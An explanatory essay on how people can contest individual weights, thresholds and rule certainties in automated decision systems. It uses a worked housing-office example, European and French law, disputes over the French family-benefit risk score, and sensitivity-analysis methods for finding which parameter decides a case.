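# Contesting individual parameters of automated decision systems

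## What can be contested in an automated decision system

An automated decision system is a procedure, usually a computer program, that turns recorded facts about a case into a decision. Public bodies use such systems to award benefits and issue parking fines, banks use them to grant or refuse loans, and employers use them to filter job applications. Each system contains parameters, which are stored values that someone chose or calculated beforehand, such as how much each consideration counts, where the line between yes and no falls, or how firmly a rule's conclusion follows from its conditions. A person who can see the parameters may agree with nearly all of them and object to one. Contesting that parameter means arguing, to someone with the power to change it, that its value is wrong, and it doesn't require changing the rest of the system.

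An official who decides case by case can leave most of these choices unstated. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (2024) explains that designers of an automated system have to spell out each stage of the process and settle many choices before anyone uses the system, and that the decision-makers inevitably disagree about how to model the situations and which principles to follow. Despite this disagreement, someone has to choose a number for the program to use.

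### A housing office with three weights

Suppose two people apply to a housing office that scores applicants from 0 to 100 on each of three criteria: need, waiting time and local connection. The office multiplies these scores by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively, adds the results, and accepts anyone whose total is at least 60.

| Criterion | Weight | A's score | A's points | B's score | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
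| Need | 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 55 | 27.5 |
| Waiting time | 0.3 | 40 | 12 | 70 | 21 |
| Local connection | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 70 | 14 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 56 | | 62.5 |

The office refuses A and accepts B. A's need exceeds B's by 25 points, but B has waited longer and has stronger ties to the area, so B comes out 6.5 points ahead under these weights. Some people will find this sensible, while others will think it is exactly what a housing office should avoid.

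A weight is the number by which the office multiplies a criterion's score before adding the scores up. The weights here sum to 1, which keeps the total on the same scale as the scores. Raising one weight therefore requires lowering another, unless the scale changes too. A threshold is the score (in other systems, the probability) at which the decision changes. The threshold here is 60.

The formula contains no rules, but the housing office might use one to set the need score, such as "if an applicant has received notice to leave, then the applicant's need is urgent." A rule certainty, or certainty factor, is a number, usually from 0 to 1, that represents how strongly the conclusion follows from the conditions. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) defines a rule as a name, a set of conditions, a set of conclusions and a certainty factor.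 If the office gives its rule a certainty of 0.8, a critic can accept the condition and the conclusion but still argue that 0.8 is too high, because some people who receive notice have somewhere else to go.

### Judgements, estimates and facts

The evidence that would show one of the office's numbers to be wrong depends on the kind of number. A's waiting time is calculated from the date of A's application, so if the office typed the wrong year, the file will show the correct one. An estimate is a claim about how often something happens. Suppose the office also predicts how likely each applicant is to fall behind on the rent. If it gives a hundred tenants a 10% chance each and thirty of them fall behind, the estimate was probably too low, regardless of anyone's views on housing policy.

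The weight on need is a normative input, a parameter that expresses a judgement about what should count and how much. No outcome could refute the weight of 0.5 the way thirty tenants in arrears can refute a forecast. A finding that long waits damage people's health would still be a reason to raise the weight on waiting time above 0.3, but someone would have to decide how strong a reason. A person contesting a normative input would need to argue that it conflicts with the law, with the office's published aims, or with how the office treats similar cases elsewhere.

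Even the scores in A's file are not purely factual. A's need score of 80 depends on how many points somebody decided to give for an overcrowded flat and for a medical condition. A dispute about the score may therefore become a dispute about those point values, which are themselves parameters.

Some numbers are both estimates and normative inputs. Suppose the office hired an analyst to set its weights, and the analyst fitted the formula to ten years of housing officers' decisions and found that a weight of 0.5 for need reproduced those decisions best. As a description of what the officers did, 0.5 is an estimate that another analyst can check. Once the office uses 0.5 to decide new cases, it also becomes a policy that need should count as much as it did in the past. The estimate can be accurate even if the policy is wrong, so telling an applicant who objects to the weight that "the data gave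 us 0.5" is true but doesn't answer the objection.

The choice of what to predict raises a similar problem. Developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they predict something observable instead. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) collects cases where the substitute was a poor one, such as using health costs as a proxy for health needs, or a school's past results as a guide to an individual pupil's grades. In the health case, every coefficient could be an accurate estimate of cost, so a critic who challenged the coefficients' accuracy would lose. The objection is to ranking patients by cost at all, which is a normative choice that may not appear anywhere in the list of stored values.

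The threshold of 60 could be a mixture too. Perhaps the office expects about as many homes to fall vacant as there are applicants above 60. The threshold would then combine a forecast of supply, which can be checked against next year's vacancies, with a judgement that homes should go to the highest scorers until they run out. When contesting a number like this, it helps to ask first whether it is accurate and then, separately, whether the office should be using it this way.

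### Who can respond, and how

A stakeholder can accept a parameter, contest it, or recalibrate it, which means changing its value while leaving the rest of the system in place. Stakeholders can choose separately for each parameter. For example, A might accept the threshold and the weight on waiting time and contest only the value of 0.2 for local connection.

Not everyone has all three responses open to them. The decision subject, the person the system decides about, can accept or contest but normally has no access to the stored values. The caseworker applies the system and may be able to override a result but not change the weight behind it. The operator, here the housing office, runs the system and can recalibrate. A regulator can order a change or forbid a value. The public, which includes future applicants and everyone who pays for the homes, has influence mostly through elected bodies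 and the press.

*Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) examines the system that Portugal's employment service uses to assess the risk of long-term unemployment. It lists four groups around the system: the technologists who built it, the policymakers who reviewed it and legislated for it, the job counsellors who use it, and the unemployed people it assesses. Each group has its own reasons for wanting to understand the system, so one form of disclosure is unlikely to suit them all.

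Caseworkers may have had no say in the design of the system they use, even though they look like insiders. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* notes that designers can never bring all the future users together. Designers instead consult pilot groups or invent typical users, and some of the eventual users have not yet joined the organisation. For example, a housing officer who starts work next year will apply a weight of 0.5 without having been consulted about it.

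Decision subjects may need help. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier research, including proposals for contesting through third-party representatives or as a group, as in a class action. Group action seems well suited to parameters, because a weight that hurts one person will hurt others with a similar profile.

### Appeal, recourse and rejection

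Contesting a parameter is easy to confuse with three other things that A might do.

Suppose A appeals the decision and shows that the office recorded the wrong application date, so the waiting-time score should be 60, not 40. A's total rises from 56 to 62 and the office accepts A. The weights and B's score stay the same. If A instead argues successfully that the weight on local connection should be below 0.2, the formula changes for every applicant, including B. Whether this helps A depends on the new value, which weight rises to compensate, and whether the office reruns old cases or applies the change only to new ones.

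A could also seek recourse, which means changing one's own circumstances so that the next decision is different. If A took a job in the district and the local-connection score rose from 20 to 40, the total would be exactly 60. Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which concerns a future decision, from contestability, which concerns a past one. They add that recourse assumes a cooperative setting, in which the person takes for granted that the decision was unproblematic and asks only how to do better. So a person who follows advice on recourse accepts the weight. The advice can also be perverse. A could pass the threshold by raising the need score from 80 to 88, but only by becoming worse off.

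Finally, A could reject the whole system, arguing that no points formula should ration homes or that this one is beyond repair. Huang and Grote treat the defence of a whole model as a matter of justification, which concerns everyone subject to it, and they put the burden of proof on the developers and the authorities that use it. In a dispute over one decision, the decision subject has to find the error. Contesting a parameter fits neither description well, because it concerns a small part of the model but affects the whole population, and it is not obvious who should bear the burden of proof. One could reasonably argue that an operator who chose a normative input owes everyone a reason for it, whether or not an applicant has found a fault. Leofante and colleagues distinguish instead between contesting an output, the reasoning that led to it and the model in general.

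### How contestability became a design aim

Interest in contestability came partly from law. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The article does not specify how a system must be designed so that people can use that right.

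Designers first studied contestability for professionals who use automated systems. Tad Hirsch and colleagues (2017), working on machine learning in mental health, proposed designing tools that support expert decisions to be contestable. Kluttz and Kohli (2019), in *Shaping Our Tools*, also had expert users in mind, and argued that contestability has distinct advantages over transparency and explainability, which policy proposals often offer as remedies for opaque systems. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) then distinguished contestability for experts from contestability for decision subjects, who challenge what a system has decided about them. An expert with a good interface can correct a prediction before it does any harm, while a refused applicant has to challenge the decision after it is made and from outside the system.

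In *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, Almada (2019) argued that people may lack the information they need to exercise the right to human intervention, and that the person who intervenes may introduce new biases. Almada concluded that the means of contesting must be a requirement at each stage of a system's life. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, insisted that the right to contest is more than a right to have a human step in or to object generally to the result. This matters for parameters because a reviewer who carefully applies the same weights will refuse A again.

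Kars Alfrink and colleagues (2022) turned these ideas into a design framework. Leofante and colleagues summarise its practices as safeguards before deployment, feedback from users, quality assurance, risk mitigation and oversight by third parties. They also observe that most methods for explaining AI systems give a person no way to get a faulty system corrected. On their own account, a contestable system needs a way to explain itself, a way to exchange arguments with the contester, and a method of redress that changes the system when the contester succeeds. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) likewise argue that disclosure in public services should connect understanding with the possibility of action.

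Leofante and colleagues list what earlier authors wanted people to be able to contest: general design, training data, training procedure, inputs, outputs and the system as a whole. The list has no separate entry for individual parameters, such as weights and thresholds, though they could count as part of the general design.

### Trusting one part and not another

People sometimes rely on automation when they shouldn't and reject it when it would help. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their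 goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's advice. Either can occur without the other. For example, a caseworker may distrust a score but follow it because overruling it takes an hour of paperwork.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They add that trust can be more or less sensitive to differences in capability, and to changes in it from one situation to the next. Calibrated trust should therefore match the system's overall reliability and also rise and fall with its reliability from case to case. Too much trust tends to make people follow wrong advice (over-reliance), and too little tends to make them reject correct advice (under-reliance).

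The standard is easy to apply to an arrears forecast, which comes true or doesn't, but harder to apply to a weight. A weight of 0.5 for need can't be reliable or unreliable until someone has said what the score is for. In Lee and See's examples, autopilots and industrial controllers, everyone roughly agrees on the goal. Their definition still allows for different goals, because it ties trust to the goals of the person who trusts. Two people who want different things from a housing office could look at the same weights and trust the office to different degrees without either being mistaken.

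Seeing the parameters might help people calibrate their trust by increasing what Lee and See call functional specificity, the extent to which trust reflects the capabilities of particular parts of a system and not just the whole. They suggest that high functional specificity may require specific information about each level of detail. A caseworker who sees only "56, refuse" can only trust or distrust the result as a whole, while one who sees the weights can trust the addition and the record of waiting times but withhold trust from the 0.2 weight for local connection.

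She could then sensibly rely on the system more in some cases than in others. She can act on the result for an applicant who scores 90 on all three criteria, even if she thinks every weight is wrong, because that applicant totals 90 under any set of weights that sums to 1. She has good reason to look again at applicant A, who scored 80 on one criterion and 20 on another and missed the threshold by four points.

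## Getting the weights, thresholds and rules disclosed

A caseworker in the housing office can look up the 0.2 weight for local connection. Applicant A has only a letter of refusal, so they have to get the weight from the office, and it won't be much use on its own.

### What a contester needs

A needs the list of criteria, the weight on each, the scale on which the office measures each, and the threshold. If the office uses rules, A also needs those, with their conditions and certainties. Readers who saw only the weights would probably misjudge which criterion matters most. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for need, 0.3 for a second criterion and 0.2 for local connection, and the office scores need from 0 to 10 but the other two from 0 to 100. Need then matters least despite having the largest weight, because it can add at most 5 points, while the second criterion can add 30 and local connection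 20.

A should also ask for the spread of past applicants' scores, without their names, because even the scale may not show how much each factor affects the ranking. If the office turns away people with little need before it scores anyone, all the remaining applicants might score between 70 and 80 on need. Need could then put one applicant at most 5 points ahead of another, despite its weight of 0.5, whereas local connection could still separate them by 20.

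A should ask for the values the office applied in A's case, including the point tables used to count an overcrowded flat towards the need score of 80, and for the version of the formula in force on the day of the decision. A should also ask who chose each number and why, and request the data behind any number that an analyst fitted to old decisions.

*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) presents recommendations for US government systems, drawn up after a workshop with officials, technology companies, academics and advocates. It recommends that agencies notify the public before adopting an automated system, and notify each person whose case the system helps to decide. The second notice should be detailed enough for that person, or a representative, to understand how the decision was made and what they would have to present to contest it. The paper adds that challengers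 may in some cases need to examine the methods, criteria, code and data with the help of experts.

Landau and colleagues also want agencies to keep records of every version of a system, including parameters learned from data, so that the same inputs give the same output when someone challenges a decision. Without these records, the housing office could give A an accurate copy of its current formula, but nobody could tell whether the office had used that version to refuse A.

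### The credit score with "equal weighting"

In the European Union the main legal route is data protection law. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The wording leaves open whether this includes the weights. The leading ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

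A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. When CK asked how it had reached that result, the company sent her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. The information it sent showed that she had very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment the phone operator had relied on.

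"Equal weighting" is a good example of a weight without a scale. If the company had converted age into a value from 0 to 10 and address into a value from 0 to 100, equal weights would have let address count for up to ten times as much as age. The court in Vienna that had to enforce CK's rights appointed an expert, who listed what she would need at a minimum:

- the personal data that went into each factor
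- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The last two items give the scale. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could verify all this. The expert's list doesn't include a threshold or the reasons for choosing any of the numbers, although the Viennese court asked the Court of Justice whether CK was entitled to know where the parameters came from.

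The Court of Justice held that CK could require a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data, but it did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The ruling still helps people who contest decisions, because the Court held that the main purpose of the right to this information is to let them express their point of view and contest the decision, and that the company had to explain why its actual result differed from the one it claimed to have reached by equal weighting.

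The Court also suggested that it could be sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. How much this reveals depends on the model. Suppose the housing office tells A that 8 more points on need, 13⅓ more on waiting time or 20 more on local connection would each have been just enough. Each change must add the same number of points to the total, so the weights must be in the ratio 1/8 to 1/13⅓ to 1/20. If A also knows that the weights sum to 1, A can work out that they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the total was 4 points short.

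This works because the formula is a weighted sum, A knows that it is, and the office has given a figure for every criterion. An applicant who receives only one of the three figures can't do the calculation. In a model where the effect of one criterion depends on the others, the figures might apply only to A's case. A couldn't learn from any of these figures why local connection has a weight of 0.2.

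The right applies at least to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an operator can argue that it does not cover a refusal that a caseworker has signed. The Court limited this argument in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, which treats producing a credit score as itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on the score.

### Which laws reach the weights

Other laws use different wording, and the most direct is France's code on relations between the public and the administration. When an administration uses an algorithm to make a decision about an individual, that person can ask for the parameters and any weights given to them, as applied to their case. The code makes exceptions, including one for the detection of offences.

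Two EU laws require operators to disclose "main parameters". The Platform Work Directive, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026, covers companies that organise work through apps, such as delivery and taxi services. They must tell workers the main parameters of their automated decision-making systems and the relative importance of each. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to set out the most significant criteria that determine what users see, and the reasons for their relative importance. This comes closer than the other laws to requiring an explanation of a weight's value, but it applies only to what appears in a feed and doesn't cover decisions such as who gets a flat.

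Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The operator must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but could do so without disclosing any weights.

| Law | Who must disclose | What they must disclose | Does it reach the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Anyone taking solely automated decisions with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied | Only as far as a clear explanation requires |
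| French administrative code | French public administrations | Parameters and weighting, as applied to the person | Yes, with exceptions |
| Platform Work Directive | Companies organising work through apps | Main parameters and their relative importance | Their relative importance, not necessarily the numbers |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms that recommend content | Main parameters and the reasons for their relative importance | Their relative importance, not necessarily the numbers |
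| AI Act, Article 86 (as adopted) | Users of certain high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not expressly |

None of these laws gives an applicant everything on A's list. "Relative importance" has the same weakness as "equal weighting", since a company could truthfully rank its criteria by weight and still mislead people about which one matters most.

### Two American disputes

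The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with a statistical model of how much their pupils' test results had improved, and used the ratings in decisions about dismissal. The private company that owned the model treated its workings as a trade secret, and even the district couldn't check the scores. In 2017 a federal court let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify that their scores were correct. The judge did not order the company to reveal anything, reasoning that if secret scores violated due process, the remedy was for the district to stop using them. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify, but the teachers were never in a position to argue that a particular number was wrong.

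Idaho's Medicaid programme used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When some budgets fell sharply, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, until a court ordered it to. The claimants' experts then found that the state had thrown out most of its historical records because of errors and built the formula on the rest. Based on this evidence, the court ruled in 2016 that the programme violated participants' right to due process. The problem would have been hard to find from the formula's weights alone, because it was in the data used to set them.

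### The French family-benefit score

France's national family allowance fund, the CNAF, calculates a risk score for each household that receives benefits, and inspectors use the scores to help choose whom to check for overpayments. In Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*, Bastien Le Querrec, a lawyer at the digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net, describes the long effort to see the formula. The association asked for the source code, but the CNAF refused, saying that publication would compromise its work against fraud. In December 2022, France's commission on access to administrative documents gave its opinion that the CNAF could withhold the current version but had to release the old ones. In 2023 the fund handed over the 2011 and 2014 versions, after blacking out some criteria that it was still using.

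Even these were informative. The association ran simulations and found that a household's score rose with the number of signs of hardship it showed. It also found criteria that targeted people on low incomes and recipients of the allowance for disabled adults, which Le Querrec considers plainly illegal. Few individual claimants could have done this work, which is a practical reason for notices to serve people's representatives too, as Landau and colleagues insist.

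In Amnesty International's *France* (2024), one of the claimants announced that a coalition of fifteen organisations had asked the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, to stop the system. The coalition later grew to 25 organisations and gained support from the Défenseur des droits, an independent public authority that protects rights. According to Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations*, the authority found in an unpublished opinion that a presumption of indirect discrimination seemed to be established.

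On 15 January 2026 the CNAF published the code of a new model. Clubic's *La CAF révèle enfin comment fonctionne l'algorithme qui déclenche les contrôles* reports that the release covered the variables, their weightings and the criteria the CNAF had excluded. The claimants welcomed the release, but in La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) they objected that transparency alone was not enough. They also said they had obtained a 2025 internal study in which the CNAF recognised that the algorithm had discriminatory effects.

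The release also left the claimants with a version problem, because the new model had come into use that same month and the decision before the court dated from the time of its predecessor, the 2018 model. In a brief to the Council of State, La Quadrature du Net (2026) reported that it had formally requested the 2018 model on 28 January and had not yet received an answer. It also pointed out that the CNAF was still defending the secrecy of its current code in a submission dated five days after it had put the new version on its own website. The claimants expected a public hearing in the spring of 2026, according to a press release from ENAR, a European anti-racism network.

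Publication allowed a more precise argument. Critics can now see that the new model leaves out nationality, sex and exact address, and accept that part. They can also see that receiving the RSA, France's minimum income benefit, or the *prime d'activité*, a supplement for low earners, still raises a household's score. The CNAF explains in Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* that recipients of these benefits declare their income every quarter, and that frequent declarations of changing amounts produce more errors. RSA recipients accounted for 13% of beneficiaries in 2024 but 51% of the checks that came from the algorithm, according to CNAF statistics in Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l'IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d'emploi*.

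These percentages don't show that the weight on the RSA is inaccurate. If RSA recipients have more overpayments, an accurate model will send inspectors to them more often. The critics could grant this and still object that frequent paperwork is a bad reason to expose poor households to more inspections. Testing the CNAF's factual claim would require the data it used to derive the weights, but the fund has not published that data. The fund also considered the allowance for disabled adults as a variable and dropped it because its link with actual overpayments was too weak, rather than on principle, so a later model fitted to other data could bring it back.

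France's employment service, France Travail, has disclosed much less about a similar tool, which selects jobseekers for checks on whether they are looking for work. La Quadrature du Net obtained an internal document and revealed the tool in July 2026, while it was still being tested. According to Journal de l'économie's *France Travail utilise désormais un algorithme pour noter chaque demandeur d'emploi*, the association knows the list of 26 variables but not the rules that turn them into a classification. One variable is whether the jobseeker has a CV online. A critic can object to any use of this variable, but can't tell how many cases it decides.

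### Trade secrets and gaming

Operators have given two main reasons for keeping their parameters secret. The first is commercial. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, if it has commercial value because of that, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A credit-rating company can plausibly claim this protection for a formula its competitors would like to copy. It is harder to see the commercial value of keeping a housing office's weight of 0.2 secret, unless the office bought the formula from a company that sells it to others.

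Even a valid trade secret does not automatically prevent disclosure. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a general rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

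This solution works better for some parameters than for others. If the company applied the wrong interval to CK's age, a judge's expert can find the error in private, without CK seeing the formula. But A objects that 0.2 is too much for local connection, and can't make that objection without knowing the figure. A public body can avoid the problem by settling the terms of access before it buys a system. Landau and colleagues want agencies to address contestability during procurement, which in Houston would have meant insisting on a way to verify the scores before anyone's job depended on them.

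The second reason is that people will game the system, as the CNAF argued. If the housing office publishes its weight on local connection, some applicants will find work in the district and others will falsely claim to live at a relative's address. The first group will have done what the office says it wants to reward, and the office can catch the second by checking addresses, which it should be doing anyway. The objection is stronger for fraud detection, since someone planning to hide income would want to know which patterns lead to an inspection. Still, much of what the French critics objected to was hard to game. For example, a household that gave up a disability allowance to lower its score would lose the money. The CNAF's earlier claim that publication would undermine its checks is also harder to believe now that it has decided to publish the weightings of its new model.

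There is also some theoretical reason to doubt that confusion about the weights protects an operator. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) models a firm that accepts anyone whose weighted total reaches a threshold. People below the threshold can put effort into raising their scores, up to a fixed limit. Those who understand the weights do just enough to pass. Those who misjudge them may stop short, do more than they need to, or give up when they could have succeeded. If enough of the people who stop short are qualified, the firm loses good candidates, and under some conditions it does worse than if everyone had gamed the system perfectly. The model doesn't directly address weights that operators hide, but people who have to guess at hidden weights will presumably misjudge them too.

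### People who are told the weights can still misuse them

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether people respond sensibly to weights they can see. In September 2024 they recruited 100 participants in the United States and asked each to advise a relative on a college application that an AI system would assess. A bar chart showed the true weight of each part of the application. Some participants saw two parts (a resume and a cover letter), and others saw four (the same two plus an interview and a LinkedIn profile). In each version the weights were either similar or clearly unequal.

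Participants had ten hours to divide between the parts. Each of the first four hours spent on a part raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5 points, and any further hour by 1 point. When the weights were similar, 21 of the 27 people who saw two parts found the best division, as did 14 of the 25 who saw four. When the weights were unequal, only 5 of the 24 who saw two parts found it, and 1 of the 24 who saw four.

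Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that people tend to underestimate the largest weight and overestimate the smallest. With two unequal parts, participants gave the more important one about two hours too few on average, and with four unequal parts, about four hours too few. In the four-part version, any time spent on the LinkedIn profile was wasted, yet 18 of the 24 participants spent some on it.

That conclusion may be premature, because the task required more than reading a chart. When an application has two parts, spending hours five to eight on the heavier part is worth more than spending the first hours on the lighter part only if the heavier part has more than twice the weight. Someone could read both bars correctly and still get this comparison wrong. Others may have thought it unwise to neglect part of an application altogether, an explanation the authors consider for the LinkedIn result.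 The study shows that people often fail to act well on accurate weights, but it is less clear that they misperceive them.

Applicants who want to contest a weight would face the same difficulty as those who want to raise their scores, because both have to work out how the weight combines with everything else. A housing office could spare A some of that work by sending the points along with the weights: 40 for need, 12 for waiting time and 4 for local connection. Ebrahimi and colleagues showed all their participants only the weights, so their study did not measure how much adding the points would help.

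## Finding which weight or threshold decides a case

Once A has the formula and the points, A can use sensitivity analysis to work out which numbers are worth arguing about. This means changing one input to a calculation and seeing how much the result changes. For a weighted score, it takes only subtraction and division, so A or an adviser can do it on paper.

### The smallest reversing change

A's total is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, where each w is a weight and each x is A's score on that criterion. Suppose the office moves an amount d of weight from criterion j to criterion i. A gains d times xᵢ on the criterion that now counts for more and loses d times xⱼ on the other, so the total changes by

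d(xᵢ − xⱼ)

The smallest reversing change is the least change in one parameter that turns the decision into its opposite. For a weight, it is the value of d at which this expression equals the shortfall:

d = shortfall / (xᵢ − xⱼ)

A scored 80 on need, 40 on waiting time and 20 on local connection, and missed the threshold by 4 points.

| Change | Calculation | Smallest reversing change |
|---|---|---|
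| Move weight from local connection to need | 4 / (80 − 20) | 0.067 |
| Move weight from waiting time to need | 4 / (80 − 40) | 0.10 |
| Move weight from local connection to waiting time | 4 / (40 − 20) | 0.20 |
| Lower the threshold | 60 − 56 | 4 points |

The third change would reduce the weight on local connection to zero, so it is only just possible. *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026), which ranks retired American coal sites for fusion plants, uses a similar formula and adds the condition that the change can't exceed the weight. It also expresses the change as a percentage of the weight. By that measure the changes in the first two rows are the same size, because local connection would lose a third of its 0.2 weight and waiting time a third of its 0.3. If the office instead raised the weight on need and cut the other two weights in proportion, the increase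 would have to be 0.083.

If A and B are competing for one home, A has to beat B's total, which also changes with the weights. When weight d moves from local connection to need, A gains 60d points and B, who scored 55 on need and 70 on local connection, loses 15d. The gap of 6.5 points therefore shrinks by 75d, and A draws level when d is 0.087, with both at 61.2. A shift of 0.067, which would have got A over the threshold, leaves A 1.5 points behind B. Moving weight from local connection to waiting time can't close the gap, because that would take a shift of 0.325 and only 0.2 is available.

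The same result can be stated as a condition on the weights: A beats B only if the weight on need exceeds 1.2 times the weight on waiting time plus twice the weight on local connection. *Using simulation to incorporate dynamic criteria into multiple criteria decision-making* (2020) reports that its preferred option stayed best unless the weight on cost exceeded the combined weights of four other criteria, including local jobs and customer satisfaction. People who don't follow the arithmetic can still judge whether such a condition is reasonable.

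### Which number is worth contesting

If a small change to a parameter would reverse the decision, the decision depends on a choice that people could reasonably have made differently. A parameter is a poor target if only a large change would reverse the decision, because even if the weight is wrong, correcting it would still leave A without a home.

A change of 0.067 in the weight and a change of 4 points in the threshold are in different units, so it isn't obvious which is smaller. The sensible way to compare them is to check whether each new value falls within the range that informed people defend. Suppose neighbouring councils give local connection a weight between 0.1 and 0.25, and nobody has ever proposed a threshold below 58. A needs either a weight of 0.133, which is inside the range, or a threshold of 56, which is outside it. A should therefore contest the weight.

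A small reversing change is not evidence that the weight is wrong. Any threshold leaves somebody just below it, and a small change will often reverse that person's decision, however carefully the office chose its numbers. A can use the reversing change to find where an argument would make a difference, but still has to supply the argument.

Changing the weights can't help some applicants near the threshold. An applicant who scored 56 on every criterion also misses by 4 points, but xᵢ − xⱼ is always zero, so only a lower threshold would help. When the weights sum to 1, the total lies between the applicant's lowest and highest scores, so anyone whose highest score is below 60 fails under any weights, and anyone whose lowest score is 60 or more passes. These shortcuts work only when the score is a weighted sum. In an argument graph, the effect of a small change depends on the other values and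 has to be calculated as a gradient.

### From one applicant to all of them

An office deciding whether to reconsider a weight will want to know how many decisions depend on it. Suppose people defend weights on need between 0.4 and 0.6. The weight on waiting time stays at 0.3, and the weight on local connection falls by as much as the weight on need rises. The table shows A, B and four more applicants.

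| Applicant | Need, waiting, local | Total at 0.4 | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.6 | Does the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 40, 20 | 50 | 56 | 62 | Yes |
| B | 55, 70, 70 | 64 | 62.5 | 61 | No |
| C | 90, 30, 60 | 63 | 66 | 69 | No |
| D | 56, 56, 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 | No |
| E | 50, 60, 90 | 65 | 61 | 57 | Yes |
| F | 40, 50, 60 | 49 | 47 | 45 | No |

Two of the six decisions depend on the disputed weight, and changing it moves them in opposite directions. E's place is the more fragile, since E falls below 60 once slightly more than 0.025 of weight moves to need. Feldman (2026) similarly warns in *The Science and Mythology of Sports Rankings* that changing one team's position to suit an ideal risks undesirable results elsewhere in the list.

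An office could run this check before it sets the weights. *Applying Data Driven Decision Making to rank Vocational and Educational Training Programs* (2024) found that slightly changing one criterion's weight would affect the final ranking far more than the same change in two others. Its method gives an expert panel this information before the panel assigns any weights.

Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues (2018), in *On Obtaining Stable Rankings*, define the stability of a ranking as the share of possible weightings that produce it. They suggest that a very small share may be a sign that someone chose the weights to get a particular outcome. One of their examples is CSMetrics, which ranks computer science departments by combining measured and predicted citations, with a single number setting the balance between them. Varying that number from 0 to 1 produces 336 different orders of the top 100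 departments. Setting it to 0.3 puts Cornell 11th, in an order that only 0.3% of weightings produce. The most stable order, which 2% of weightings produce, puts Cornell 10th, in place of the University of Toronto.

The 0.3% figure alone is weak evidence for that, because this measure requires all hundred departments to stay in exactly the same order.

An equal split among 336 orders would also give each one roughly 0.3%. In *The General Stability of Ranking*, Chen and Jagadish (2026) propose a more flexible measure, which can count only the changes that matter to a decision. In their example, the top ten applicants gain admission and the top three also get scholarships. Swapping the first and second applicants affects neither admissions nor scholarships, but swapping the tenth and eleventh changes who gets in. This count is more useful to anyone contesting a weight. Chen and Jagadish add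 that a stable ranking isn't necessarily the most appropriate one.

### Trying every combination of weights

The table of six applicants varies only two weights. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) varies all of them at once. As Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026), in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, explain, a computer draws a set of weights at random from those considered admissible, ranks everyone with them, and repeats this many times. The results give several measures:

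- The rank acceptability index is the share of draws in which an applicant takes a given place.
- The central weight vector is the average of the draws that put an applicant first, so it describes the priorities of someone who would choose that applicant.
- The confidence factor is the probability that the applicant does come first under those average weights, which can be below 1 if the scores are uncertain.

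*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) applies SMAA to country rankings and adds a pairwise winning index, the probability that one alternative beats another. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) mentions SMAA-TRI, a variant that sorts cases into categories, such as accept or refuse.

With three criteria and known scores, A's results can be calculated exactly using geometry instead of random sampling. If every combination of weights that sums to 1 is equally likely, A reaches the threshold in 17% of them and beats B in 15%. The central weights for A against B (the average of the combinations in which A beats B) are about 0.74 for need, 0.15 for waiting time and 0.11 for local connection. On these figures, different weights look fairly unlikely to overturn the refusal.

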